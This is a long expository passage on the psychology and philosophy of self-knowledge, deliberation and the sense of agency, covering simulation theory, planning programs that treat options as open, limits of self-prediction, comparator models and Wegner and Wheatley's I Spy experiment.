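Simulation theorists think that people understand others by using themselves as a model. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, the philosopher Robert Gordon asks why a brain would devote resources to learning and storing a theory about systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. For example, people expect a stranger to walk round a puddle in his path. Gordon thinks this is probably because they know they would avoid it themselves, not because they have learned it by watching pedestrians. If the stranger is running a hundred-metre race, people can imagine wanting both to win and to stay dry, and see which desire is stronger.

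Gordon thinks people start by assuming that others share all their beliefs and desires, then correct that assumption where it leads to wrong predictions. This saves effort, as video compression does by recording only what changes between frames. So the agent model's efficiency does not show whether people understand themselves by using their model of others, or the reverse. Gordon points out that Baker and colleagues, who tested how people infer goals from movement through a maze, accepted that simulation would explain their results as well as a theory would.

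Simulation theorists disagree about self-knowledge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks people recognise their own mental states by introspection and then attribute similar states to others. Gordon thinks they can often do without introspection. For example, a customer who wants to know whether she believes the café is open only has to ask herself whether it is open.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tested the idea on a computer. They trained one program to collect food on a grid and another to reach the grid's lower-left edge. A third system then watched the edge-seeker, using what the food collector had learned as its first guess about how agents behave. A decoy moved at random on the same grid. The system learned to imitate the edge-seeker and performed nearly as well, so it could tell the agent from the decoy. This suggests that simulation is feasible, but Kuhn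 and colleagues did not report a comparison with a system that lacked the first guess, so it is unclear how much the guess helped.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in the 1970s that introspection evolved because social animals gain so much from predicting one another. An animal that can observe how its own fear or hunger leads to action can use the same model to predict its rivals.

### A separate monitor

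Nichols and Stich agree that people use a theory of mind to understand others, but think they detect their own mental states with a much simpler mechanism that needs no theory. If the customer believes that the café is open, this mechanism copies the belief, adds "I believe that" to the front and stores the result as a new belief. It works the same way for desires and intentions.

The monitor therefore lets the customer know that she wants tea, but not why she wants it or what she would have ordered if the tea had run out. For that she has to reason about her mental states, and Nichols and Stich think she does this with the same theory of mind she uses on her friends. If so, gaps in her theory of mind will lead her to misjudge her own motives.

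These accounts suggest different things about children, autistic people and people with schizophrenia. Autistic people often find it harder to work out what others think, and some people with schizophrenia feel that someone else controls their actions or thoughts. Some of the predictions are looser than others, and neither Dennett nor Hohwy and Michael take a position on autism or schizophrenia.

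| Account | Children | Autism | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopnik | Questions about oneself and others become easy at about the same age | Difficulty understanding others brings similar difficulty understanding oneself | Loss of self-knowledge comes with trouble understanding others |
| Peter Carruthers | No fixed order, since children have extra evidence about themselves | Trouble identifying one's own beliefs and decisions, but not one's own images | Nobody loses knowledge of their own beliefs and decisions while still understanding other people's |
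| Dennett | A unified self develops along with conversation | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Hohwy and Michael | Children model others, then grow to fit the model | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Goldman and Humphrey | Children recognise a state in themselves before attributing it to others | Self-knowledge can survive difficulty understanding others | Loss of self-knowledge makes others harder to understand |
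| Gordon | Children assume that others share their outlook, then learn to correct for differences | Difficulty making these corrections need not affect self-knowledge | People can mistake whose intention they are detecting |
| Nichols and Stich | Children detect their own states early, whatever they understand about others | Self-detection can survive difficulty understanding others | Self-detection can fail on its own |

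### What children get wrong

The best-known evidence for the self-application thesis comes from an experiment by Gopnik and Janet Astington. They showed children a sweet box, then opened it to reveal pencils. They asked what another child, Nicky, would think was inside, and what the children themselves had thought before they saw the pencils. Many three-year-olds said that Nicky would expect pencils and that they had expected pencils too. Children who answered one question correctly also tended to answer the other correctly, as Gopnik would predict. The errors about themselves are striking because the children were denying a belief they had held a few minutes earlier.

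Nichols and Stich reply that the second question tests memory. They suggest that the monitor correctly detected the child's belief that there were sweets, but left only a weak memory of it. The child then answers "pencils" because an immature theory of mind, which tends to assume that everyone's beliefs are true, overrides that memory. Nichols and Stich admit that this would look like special pleading without independent evidence, and cite an experiment by the psychologists Tim German and Alan Leslie. Children hid a biscuit, someone moved it without their seeing, and they then looked for it in the wrong place. Some watched a video of their own search, and others watched a video of another child in the same situation. Those who watched themselves were much more likely to explain that the searcher had been wrong about where the biscuit was. If children relied only on a single theory to understand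 both themselves and others, a reminder of their own search should not have helped them more than seeing another child's.

Children also judge their own minds better than other people's on other tasks. Heinz Wimmer and his colleagues asked three-year-olds whether they knew what was in a box, after either letting them look inside or not. The children answered well, but did worse when asked almost word for word the same question about another child. There is a similar gap in studies of pretending. In one, three-year-olds watched television characters sit on a bench and pretend to be on an aeroplane, and 90% wrongly said that the characters were thinking about the bench. In another, more than 80% could correctly say whether they themselves had first imagined a blue dog or a red balloon. Nichols and Stich acknowledge that these two tasks do not match exactly.

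Self-reports can still be badly wrong. Experimenters asked hungry children about their hunger before and after a snack. Afterwards, 30 to 40% of the three-year-olds said they had not been hungry before eating.

The results count against a strict version of Gopnik's view, which holds that children have only the same kind of evidence about themselves as about others. They are less of a problem for Peter Carruthers, who thinks that childhood data cannot settle the debate. A child can tell whether she knows what is in a box by noticing whether "a ball" or a picture of one comes to mind, but she has no such clue about what the child next to her knows. Similarly, watching her own search might remind her what she was picturing at the time.

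Researchers also dispute when children begin to understand beliefs. Hohwy and Michael cite studies suggesting that infants track other people's beliefs in their second year or earlier, although attempts to repeat some of those studies have had mixed results. If the original findings hold up, children have a theory of beliefs before age four, and three-year-olds may fail the sweet-box test for some other reason.

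Infants also appear to learn about others from their own experience. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks let twelve-month-olds find out that they could not see through a blindfold. Afterwards, these infants were less likely than other infants to look where a blindfolded adult turned her head. Eighteen-month-olds who had practised with a trick blindfold that they could see through treated the adult as if she could see. Simulation theorists would expect these results, but the infants could also have learned a general rule about blindfolds from their own case and applied it to the adult, which would fit a theory of mind equally well.

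### Autism and schizophrenia

The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé suggested that autistic people may know as little about their own minds as about other people's. In line with this, Simon Baron-Cohen found that autistic children who failed a question about someone else's false belief also tended to fail one about their own. But the question about their own belief depends on memory, as it does for three-year-olds.

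Hurlburt, Happé and Frith also used the beeper method with three adults who had Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis now included under autism. The adults could describe their inner experience, mostly as pictures. Nichols and Stich take this kind of evidence to show that people can monitor themselves even if they have trouble understanding others. Peter Carruthers can reply that he already accepts that people can introspect pictures.

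In 2021 Toby Nicholson, David Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, reported a more direct test. Autistic children and teenagers were less accurate than others when they explicitly judged their own performance. In another experiment, adults without autism judged their own performance less accurately while doing a mind-reading task, and the researchers used other second tasks to check that this wasn't just the effect of doing two things at once. This is some of the best evidence that judging oneself and reading other minds share resources. But the experiments tested how well people judge their own performance, and a person who does that poorly might still know perfectly well that she has decided on tea.

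Schizophrenia might provide the reverse case. Some patients who feel that others control their actions do well on tests of understanding other people, and Nichols and Stich have argued that these patients' self-monitoring has failed while their understanding of others still works. Peter Carruthers disagrees, arguing that the problem may instead lie in how the brain predicts the effects of its own movements, and that a fault there need not affect anyone's knowledge of their beliefs or decisions. Gordon mentions a related explanation by Marc Jeannerod and Elisabeth Pacherie, who think the brain represents an intention the same way whoever has it and uses further information to work out whose it is. If that information is misleading, a patient could correctly detect an intention but attribute it to the wrong person.

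The philosopher Glenn Carruthers raises a different objection, aimed at Wegner's theory that people feel like the agent of an action when they infer that one of their mental states caused it. Children can identify who did something before they understand how intentions relate to actions. Autistic people also have a sense of agency, although he thinks they lack the resources for such an inference. The argument from autism is weaker, because many autistic people pass standard tests of understanding beliefs. But if a toddler can know that she knocked over a cup without understanding what an intention is, then the judgment "I did it" cannot always depend on applying a full agent model to oneself. It could depend on a simpler model, like the one Gergely and Csibra attribute to infants, or on signals from one's own movements.

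### Evidence and conjecture

The self-application thesis is best supported for claims like "I chose it for this reason", since even Nichols and Stich think that people use their theory of mind to explain their own behaviour. It is less certain for "I chose tea". The customer may detect her decision directly or infer it from silent words and images, and both methods would usually give her the same answer. The experiments with children suggest that she has some advantage over an observer, but they do not show whether it comes from a special mechanism or from better evidence.

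Claims about evolution are much harder to test. Peter Carruthers argues that if introspection had evolved separately, we should find signs of it, and that we don't. Some researchers think they have found such signs in monkeys, which skip a difficult trial when they are likely to get it wrong, as if they knew they were unsure. Carruthers replies that a monkey could do this because its belief about the right answer is weak, without any belief about its own mind. Even if he is right about monkeys, this would not show that human self-knowledge began as a by-product of reading others. Humphrey's proposal gives social life just as large a role but reverses the order, putting self-knowledge before the reading of others, and the behaviour of living people is compatible with both.

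The evolutionary part of Dennett's account is also conjecture. Having to answer questions plausibly encourages people to describe themselves as unified agents, but that description need not be innate. Children could learn it from scratch, in the way Hohwy and Michael describe, as adults keep asking them what they want and why they did things. A self-model might also have been useful before anyone could ask questions, since an animal that plans ahead benefits from predicting what it will do next.

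## Must a deciding system see its own options as open?

An animal that never met another of its kind would have nobody to predict or answer to, but it might still have to choose between two paths. If it chose by comparing where they led, it would have to consider taking each, although it could take only one. People may feel that several options are open because any system that chooses by comparison has to treat them that way. This would explain part of the sense of agency without relying on an understanding of other minds.

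### Three drinks

Suppose a simple program orders drinks for the café customer. It scores each drink by how well it would suit her, giving coffee 3, tea 7 and hot chocolate 5. It first supposes that it orders coffee, which becomes the favourite. It then supposes that it orders tea, which scores higher and replaces coffee. Finally it supposes that it orders hot chocolate, which scores lower than tea, so tea remains the favourite and the program orders it.

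Nothing in the program is random, so given the same values it will order tea every time. But it has to evaluate the two drinks it will reject, because it can identify tea as the best only by comparing it with them. To evaluate only tea, it would need the answer before it started. It also uses the rejected drinks' values if the café runs out of tea, when it orders hot chocolate because that drink's value of 5 is higher than the other's 3. Treating each drink as one it can order is therefore part of its method.

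To work this way, the program needs only a list of actions and an estimate of what would follow from each. It does not need to believe that it might really order coffee or that its choice is not already fixed, and it does not need to feel anything. A few lines of code would be enough, and hardly anyone would think that such code experiences freedom.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, described this kind of choice as a deterministic process that uses a nondeterministic theory. The theory gives the result of each action without specifying which one the agent will take. If Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that follows when the agent does *a* in situation *s*, a second rule makes the choice:

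Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and otherwise *a*₂.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who would have $2 million after one action and $1 million after the other. The theory of results leaves both futures open. Once we add the rule for choosing and the fact that John prefers more money, it follows that he takes the $2 million. The two descriptions are compatible because the theory of results was incomplete.

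McCarthy thinks people have a sensation of free will because they can introspect the stage when they have identified their options but not yet chosen. This goes beyond the logic of choosing because it is a claim about which parts of human decision-making people can observe, and he offers no experiment to support it.

Some programs, such as AlphaGo's policy network, pick good moves without comparing options. McCarthy mentions noughts and crosses, which has so few positions that a program can look up the right move in a table. In people, practice similarly replaces comparison with an automatic response. A customer who orders tea out of habit may never consider coffee, though she may still say afterwards that she could have had it. Her report would then be based on thinking about coffee only after she ordered.

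McCarthy doubted that even apes usually compare consequences, but he proposed a way to test this. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and lands near either the ape or a rival. Each baffle can be set in one of two ways, which gives 64 arrangements. If the ape practises on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without trial and error, it has probably learned to work out where the prize will go.

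### A robot beside a bomb

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2001), in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, argues that a planner must also treat its own decision as exempt from the causes it models. He imagines a robot standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot predicts events using a model of its surroundings, in which R stands for the robot. Since the robot has no plans to move, its model predicts that the bomb will destroy R. But the robot has a standing order to avoid damage, so it makes a new plan and rolls away.

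A chain of causes led from what the robot, R, perceived to its prediction and then to its movement. R can't include this whole chain in its model, because the model's own operation is one of the links. A complete model would have to contain a complete model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Simulating R on a faster processor wouldn't help, because the simulated R would also look for a faster processor. R can conclude only that the bomb will destroy it if it stays and won't if it rolls away. McDermott says that R must therefore treat its own action as open, or "still being solved for". He defines free will as making decisions with a causal model that marks the symbols for oneself as exempt from causality.

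Lenart (2007), in *Hardwired Freedom*, objects that this explains the experience of freedom but not freedom itself. McDermott anticipated a similar complaint, that he was confusing free will with a belief in free will. He replied that he meant a belief that one is exempt from causal laws, and that such a belief is the only kind of free will the universe is likely to provide.

It also does not follow that the robot must believe itself exempt from causation. Someone solving *x* + 3 = 10 treats *x* as unknown, even though the equation already fixes it at 7. Similarly, the robot can treat its own action as undecided without believing that nothing determines what it will do. McDermott seems to accept this when he writes that a robot may believe everything it does has a cause and still need reasons for its choices.

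Philosophers have long disagreed about whether deliberation requires a belief that one's options are undetermined. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, notes that many have thought it does. He suggests that Kant may have meant this when he said that a rational being must regard itself as free. The three-drink program counts against the stronger versions of this view, since it can compare its options without any beliefs about determinism.

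Ismael describes more carefully what the planner leaves out. As Deery and Nahmias explain, she thinks that people who are deliberating set aside the causes of their choice and let it vary freely, so that they can see what would follow from each option. Suppose the customer tends to order coffee after a bad night, and bad nights give her headaches. She will then often have headaches on days when she orders coffee, even if coffee is harmless. If she imagined ordering coffee and inferred that she must have slept badly, she would wrongly count a headache as an effect of the coffee. She avoids this mistake by ignoring why she might order it and considering only its effects.

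A person can accept that her choice has causes, and include them when she is explaining the choice rather than making it. Ismael compares the model used for making a choice and the model used for explaining it to views of the same building from close up and from far away.

### What a planner means by "could"

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, traces the word "could" to the same kind of planning. He describes a program that starts from its present situation and collects all the situations it can find a way to reach. If someone can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, they can reach Berkeley. Every such chain must start with an action the planner can simply take, so the program labels its basic actions as reachable without further proof. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain does something similar, and that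 from the inside this label feels like "I can do that".

The planner also needs a label for situations it has ruled out, such as those that would break the laws of physics. Yudkowsky suggests that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they apply this label to every action but one, which conflicts with their feeling that they can do several things. He thinks they mistake a feature of their planning for a feature of the world.

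Yudkowsky reads "I could do it" as "I could do it if I wanted". In this sense, a man at the top of a cliff could jump off even if his brain makes it physically impossible for him to want to. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from saying that something has some probability of happening. "I could have a heart attack at any time" may be true, but "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" is probably not.

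In his follow-up essay *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that he feels free when he believes he could carry out any of several actions without interference, doesn't yet know which he will take, and is still judging their consequences. If this is all the feeling indicates, it is usually accurate, though it could mislead someone who doesn't know they are locked in a room. But Yudkowsky is partly recommending how to interpret the feeling, and people may not all experience it that way. Deery and Nahmias mention that some philosophers think people feel less free when they are torn between options than when they deliberate and reach a confident decision. If that is right, not knowing what one will do may matter less to the feeling than Yudkowsky suggests.

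### The customer who does the opposite

Yudkowsky also says that a planner cannot know which action it will choose until it has finished choosing. Some agents seem to make prediction even harder. For example, a machine might tell each customer whether she will order tea or coffee, and one contrary customer might always order the other drink. The table compares her with two other customers.

| Customer | Order after hearing "tea" | Order after hearing "coffee" | Announcements that would be right |
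|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | Coffee | Tea | Neither |
| Takes no notice | Tea | Tea | "Tea" |
| Goes along with it | Tea | Coffee | Either |

The machine cannot correctly announce what the contrary customer will do, however much information it has about her brain. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) sets out the problem as three assumptions that cannot all be true: one process always predicts accurately, a second always does something other than what is predicted, and the second successfully uses the first.

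The contrary customer's order is still determined, because she follows a rule as strict as that of a customer who always has tea. A waiter who knows her rule and hears the machine say "tea" can write "coffee" on a slip of paper, keep it in his pocket and be right every time. So earlier events can fix what someone will do even when nobody can correctly tell her what it is. Some people have nonetheless taken a related claim, that nobody can know now what they will only decide later, as a refutation of determinism, according to the encyclopedia entry *Self Prediction*.

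The contrary customer has the same trouble if she makes the prediction herself, because as soon as she concludes she will have tea, she orders coffee. In *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* (2023), Braddon-Mitchell and Miller discuss a similar example from Ismael, in which someone asks a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "No". Both "Yes" and "No" would be wrong, because displaying either one makes the other correct. They agree with Ismael that a complete system cannot reliably predict itself, and add that a finite machine would need extra parts to represent itself, then more parts to represent those, without end.

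People can still make rough predictions about themselves. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe Pippa, an academic in Michigan who is considering a job in Hong Kong. During a break she realises she is almost certain to stay, as a friend has already guessed. She then goes back to comparing the jobs and decides to stay. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that one process in Pippa's mind deliberates while another predicts the result, and that the prediction is accurate because it has no effect on the deliberation.

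Pippa can therefore deliberate without much doubt about the outcome, as long as she doesn't treat her prediction as a reason for staying. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also question how much the limits on self-prediction explain. Our ancestors never had the information or computing power to predict themselves in detail. If failing to predict oneself makes the future feel open, this practical failure would have been enough, whether or not perfect self-prediction is impossible in principle.

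### Beliefs that make themselves true

The customer who goes along with the machine has the opposite problem, because any prediction it gives her will turn out to be right. The philosopher David Velleman thinks that ordinary intentions are like this. In his view, intending to order tea is believing that you will order it, where the belief leads you to do so. Whether the customer concludes that she will have tea or that she will have coffee, she will be right. Velleman calls this freedom in what one can correctly believe "epistemic freedom". Ismael has a related account of why the future seems open to someone making a decision.

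This is different from not knowing. Suppose the waiter tosses a coin and covers it with his hand. The customer doesn't know how it landed, but either "heads" or "tails" is already wrong, and believing one of them won't make it true. If she sees the coin, she has to accept how it landed. But when it comes to her own order, she may have ten years of evidence that she always has tea and still not be mistaken to conclude "I'll have coffee", if that conclusion led her to order it.

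If determinism is true, earlier causes fix which conclusion a person reaches when she deliberates. She can still have epistemic freedom, because it concerns what would be true if she reached either conclusion. In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) sees an advantage in such accounts because they use only ordinary beliefs to explain why people seem free. These beliefs are less mysterious than the appearance of freedom itself.

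These beliefs come true only when the person has enough control. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane without a parachute cannot make herself go up by concluding that she will. McDermott describes an alcoholic who thinks that he has decided to drink on every previous morning and will do so again, so he might as well have a drink now. He may be wrong to think himself powerless, but thinking so helps make it true. If he sincerely decided to stop, he might still fail.

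A belief can also bring about an action without being a decision. A nervous speaker may stammer because she expects to, but she hasn't chosen to stammer. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes asking whether you will lose from asking whether to lose. You can ask the first question about anyone, and you answer it with evidence, but you can ask the second only for yourself, and you answer it with reasons for or against losing. Answering either question leaves you with a view of your future. The speaker has evidence that she will stammer but sees nothing in favour of doing it. The customer concludes that she will have tea because she thinks it is the better drink.

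### Could she have had coffee?

Suppose the customer has compared the drinks, ordered tea, and now says that she could have had coffee. The comparison supports her claim if she means that nothing she had settled ruled out either drink until she finished comparing them. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart read similar remarks about objects this way. He thought people who say a fallen plate could have broken mean that, for all they knew before it landed, it would break.

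But the customer usually also means that coffee was available. Deery (2014), in *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?*, imagines that you wake at night and feel free to switch on the light or leave it off. In one version you are right, and in the other a drug has paralysed you without your knowledge. You are undecided and feel the same in both, but choosing to switch on the light would work only in the first.

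The comparison doesn't support the claim that exactly the same past could have led to either drink. If the three-drink program ran again from the start with the same values, it would consider coffee and order tea again. The customer's brain may or may not work like that, but she can't tell from remembering that she considered coffee. Even in a deterministic world, it can be true that nothing she had settled ruled out either drink.

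The philosopher John Searle thinks that when people choose, they sense they could be doing something else right now, "all other conditions remaining the same". An experiment by Deery, Matt Bedke and Shaun Nichols offers him some support. They asked people to choose between two options, such as two charities, and over 91% reported feeling free to choose either one. After learning what determinism means, participants said this feeling was inconsistent with it, whether the choice was real or imagined and whether or not it had moral importance.

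That might be evidence of what choosing feels like, or only of how people interpret the feeling. The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks they misinterpret it. He thinks people can observe by introspection that their experience does not present a choice as determined, and that they mistakenly infer from this that it presents the choice as undetermined. Nichols objects that a headache does not present itself as determined either, but nobody concludes from this that it is undetermined.

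Deery and Nahmias set out Deery's answer to this. When people deliberate, they let their choice vary freely and ignore its causes, including some they know about. They never have to do this with a headache, since they can't choose whether to have one. When an experimenter then asks them to imagine that earlier causes allow only one choice, they have two models in mind, one in which the choice can go several ways and one in which it can't, and the models seem to conflict. On this account, the experience suggests the openness Searle describes, but people don't experience the same past as allowing either choice.

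In the 2014 paper, Deery offered a different defence, granting for the sake of argument that Searle is right about what the experience represents. He compared the experience to seeing a red apple. Even if the apple lacks the simple colour it appears to have, seeing it still differs from hallucinating it. The experience of red can be accurate in a second sense if whatever normally causes it is present. Similarly, the experience of freedom could be false about determinism but accurate in this second sense when a person has the abilities that normally underlie it. This explains the error of the person paralysed at night, who lacks those abilities. But this standard of accuracy is much easier to meet, and someone who agrees with Searle may reply that it leaves out what the experience seemed to represent.

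The planning argument can't settle which of them describes the experience correctly, but it weakens the case for treating the experience as evidence against determinism. A person whose choices were all determined would still have to compare her options without assuming which one she would choose, so she could easily come to feel and say the same things as Searle.

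## How does the feeling of having done something arise?

Comparing drinks may explain why the customer's options seem open before she orders, but not why she feels that she is the one acting. When she picks up her cup, she knows without checking that nobody else is moving her hand. Some psychologists trace this feeling to the system that controls movement. Others, following Daniel Wegner, think people infer that they caused an action, much as they infer that one billiard ball set another rolling. If Wegner is right, the self-application thesis covers even the simple report "I did it".

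### Predicting one's own movements

In 1992 Christopher Frith proposed the first version of the comparator model, to explain the feeling of outside control in schizophrenia. Suppose the customer reaches for her cup. In the later version that Roselli, Navare and colleagues describe in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency* (2026), the feeling of agency arises in four steps:

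1. Her brain sends a command to the muscles of her arm.
2. It makes a copy of the command.
3. From the copy, it predicts what she will feel and see as her arm moves.
4. It compares this prediction with the signals that actually come back.

When a person lifts her arm, her brain uses the command it sends to predict the signals that will come back from the arm. If the signals match the prediction, she feels that she made the movement. If a friend lifts her arm instead, her brain has sent no command, so it has no prediction for the signals to match.

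Several findings suggest that the brain makes such predictions. When people's eyes jump, the image slides across the retina, yet the room seems to stay still. Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets*, explain that visual areas receive a copy of the command to the eyes and use it to compensate. People also feel their own touch less strongly than somebody else's. Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, describes an experiment in which people moved one hand and a pair of robotic arms relayed the movement as a touch on the other palm. The more the robots delayed the touch or shifted it in space, the stronger it felt.

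Frith thought that these predictions served mainly to control movement. Signals from the arm take time to reach the brain, so a prediction lets the brain correct a bad reach before the hand knocks over the cup. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) notes that later versions of the model keep this evolutionary explanation. If this explanation is right, the feeling of agency grew out of movement control, which is useful even to an animal that never has to predict what other animals will do.

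But a sensation can weaken without a matching prediction. Eckert and colleagues point out that people are also less sensitive to an experimenter's touch on a limb they are moving, although they could not have predicted that touch from their own command to move. This loss of sensitivity can begin 400 milliseconds before the movement.

The model also doesn't easily explain why people who get no feedback to compare can still feel in control. Some people who have lost an arm feel that they can still move it, and some patients with no sensation in their limbs still feel that they control actions they can see but not feel. Defenders of the model can suggest that the brain simulates the missing signals. Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018), in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, report that such cases require awkward changes to the model but do not refute it.

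Comparing arm signals leaves a larger gap when the effect is further from the body. The customer can tell from the comparison that she pressed a light switch, but if the light comes on after a delay, she also has to work out whether her press caused it.

### Thoughts that come first

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You look back later, have the same thought, and the branch moves again. You would probably start to feel that you were moving it. Wegner and Wheatley think people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. People have ideas about what their limbs will do, see their limbs do it, and conclude that the ideas caused the movement.

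Wegner and Wheatley propose that this inference depends on three conditions. The first, priority, is that the thought must come shortly before the action. A woman who imagines tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and does it absent-mindedly days later will not feel that she willed it. They guess that the thought must come no more than three to thirty seconds beforehand, based on how long people usually keep something in mind.

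The second condition is consistency between the thought and the action. If you hold a weight on a chain, moving your hand one way pushes the weight the other way, and you soon find it hard to match its swings to anything you meant to do. People therefore often feel that the pendulum moves by itself.

The third is exclusivity, meaning that no other cause is apparent. Under hypnosis, for example, people may think about raising an arm and then raise it, but feel that the hypnotist's suggestion caused the movement.

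On this theory, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action. These processes may be linked, but the person cannot observe the link and would have the same feeling without it. Wegner and Wheatley describe this as taking Dennett's "intentional stance" towards oneself, so their theory is a version of the self-application thesis. They accept that the feeling can be good evidence that a thought caused an action, especially in someone who interprets herself well, but say it is never conclusive. Whether thoughts do cause actions is a separate question.

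In *Agency, authorship, and illusion* (2005), the philosopher Eddy Nahmias doubts that the three conditions are enough. He cites Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move again by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, yet she described herself as "disembodied" and lacked a normal sense of agency. Nahmias also doubts that the conditions are necessary. A skilled pianist does not think of each note before playing it, but still feels that she is the one playing.

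Wegner and Wheatley similarly object to any explanation based only on signals from the muscles, because people also feel that they are doing something when they concentrate or work out a sum, which don't require any movement. So the comparator model best explains what Christina lost, but Wegner's theory accounts better for mental actions.

### Combining the evidence

The two accounts are compatible if the brain weights both kinds of evidence by their reliability, as Synofzik and colleagues propose. James Moore and Paul Fletcher later suggested a formula in which each cue's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty.

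Here is an invented example. The customer pushes the café door just as somebody pulls it from the other side. Signals from her arm suggest that she did 80% of the work, give or take 10 percentage points. What she can see of the other person suggests that she did 20%, give or take 20 points. The arm signals get a weight proportional to 1/100 and sight gets one proportional to 1/400, so the arm counts four times as much:

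(0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 68%.

If her arm is numb with cold, the uncertainty in the signal from it might rise to 40 points. Sight then counts four times as much as that signal, and the estimate falls to 32%. She feels less responsible for opening the door, even though she pushed just as hard.

Averaging makes sense only when both cues concern the same event. When a ventriloquist speaks, the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet because the brain assumes that the voice and the moving mouth have one source. Combining the voice with the movements of a waiter at the back of the room would be a mistake. Bayesian causal-inference models therefore add an earlier step, in which the brain estimates how likely two signals are to share a source. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) applies this idea to actions and their effects. If someone presses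 a switch and a light comes on at once, she probably caused it. If it comes on a minute later, she probably didn't, unless she knows the switch is slow.

Eckert and colleagues used a related model to explain why people feel their own movements less strongly. In this model, the brain infers whether a sensation has an internal or an external cause and weakens those it infers to be internal. The model fitted data from two experiments fairly well. In one, 23 people watched a video of a moving hand and judged whether it lagged behind their own. They noticed delays less well when they moved their hand themselves than when a machine moved it.

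These models can include the comparator's prediction as well as Wegner's three conditions. But as Braun and colleagues point out, the models do not specify how many cues there are, which makes them hard to prove wrong. They do suggest that one could fool a person about what she has done by making the signals from her own movements uninformative and then supplying misleading evidence of other kinds.

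### The I Spy experiment

Wegner and Wheatley set up a situation much like this with 51 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Each student sat across from someone who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a 12-centimetre square board fixed on top of a computer mouse. They moved it together in slow circles, which moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys from the children's book *I Spy*.

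The experimenter asked the pair to stop the cursor about every 30 seconds. After each stop, each of them marked a line to show how much they had personally intended it. One end of the line was labelled "I allowed the stop to happen" and the other "I intended to make the stop". Wegner and Wheatley converted the marks into percentages.

The student and her partner both wore headphones. The student heard ten seconds of music when it was time to stop, and on each trial she also heard a word, such as "swan". She believed her partner was hearing music too, but with different words. In fact the partner was hearing instructions, which on most trials were to let the student make the stop. On four trials, the partner was told to steer the cursor to a particular toy and stop there midway through the student's music. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the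 stop, or 1 second after it.

If priority matters, she should feel more responsible when the word comes just before the stop, and the ratings fit this. They averaged about 45% when the word came too early or too late, and about 60% or a little more when it came one or five seconds before the stop. The average was 52% for all forced stops and 56% for stops that the partner left to the student.

The students might have helped to steer towards the toys they heard named. Wegner and Wheatley checked this using the stops that their assistant had not forced. The cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy when the word named it and 7.83 centimetres away when the word named something else, a difference that was not significant. They concluded that the words alone did not draw the students to the toys, so the students probably had not helped with the forced stops either.

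The evidence is rather weak. The assistant could not always force the stop, so each timing had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by much.

Nahmias objects that the ratings were also too low to show that students felt they had made the stops. An increase from 45% to 60% may mean only that they went from leaning slightly against the idea to slightly towards it. They were hardly more confident about the stops that their partner had left to them, which seems reasonable when two people have their hands on the same mouse.

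Reimer (2020) argues in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, developing a point by the philosopher Sven Walter, that the students may really have contributed to the forced stops. Two people moving a board together have to respond to each other's pushes. A student who feels the board drifting towards the swan may go along with it or even add a push, and she would then be right to claim part of the stop. Wegner and Wheatley's check does not rule this out, because it covers only trials on which the assistant was not steering towards anything. In interviews afterwards, students said they had often searched the picture for the toys they heard named. A student who had just found the swan might well have resisted less when the cursor headed for it.

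It is also unclear what the students were rating. Wegner and Wheatley wanted to know whether the students felt that a thought had caused the stop. Reimer suggests that they may instead have rated how much their hands had pushed the board. They had another reason to mark the intended end of the line, because the music was their cue to stop and they probably did intend to stop at about that time, whoever chose the place.

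In Wegner and Wheatley's defence, the ratings are hard to explain unless the timing of the word mattered. The partner made the same kind of stop each time, but the students claimed a larger part in it when they heard the word just beforehand. Either the word changed what they felt, as Wegner and Wheatley think, or it changed how much they helped to make the stop. The experiment does not settle which, but it gives some support to the idea that a well-timed thought can raise a person's estimate of her own part in a joint action.

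### Other people's hands

Wegner, Betsy Sparrow and Lea Winerman later removed the shared control in a study nicknamed "helping hands". Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) describe the set-up in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. A participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides. An experimenter stood behind her and reached forward through the sleeves, so that in a mirror the arms looked like the participant's own. Some participants heard instructions, such as to make an "OK" sign, just before the hands carried them out.

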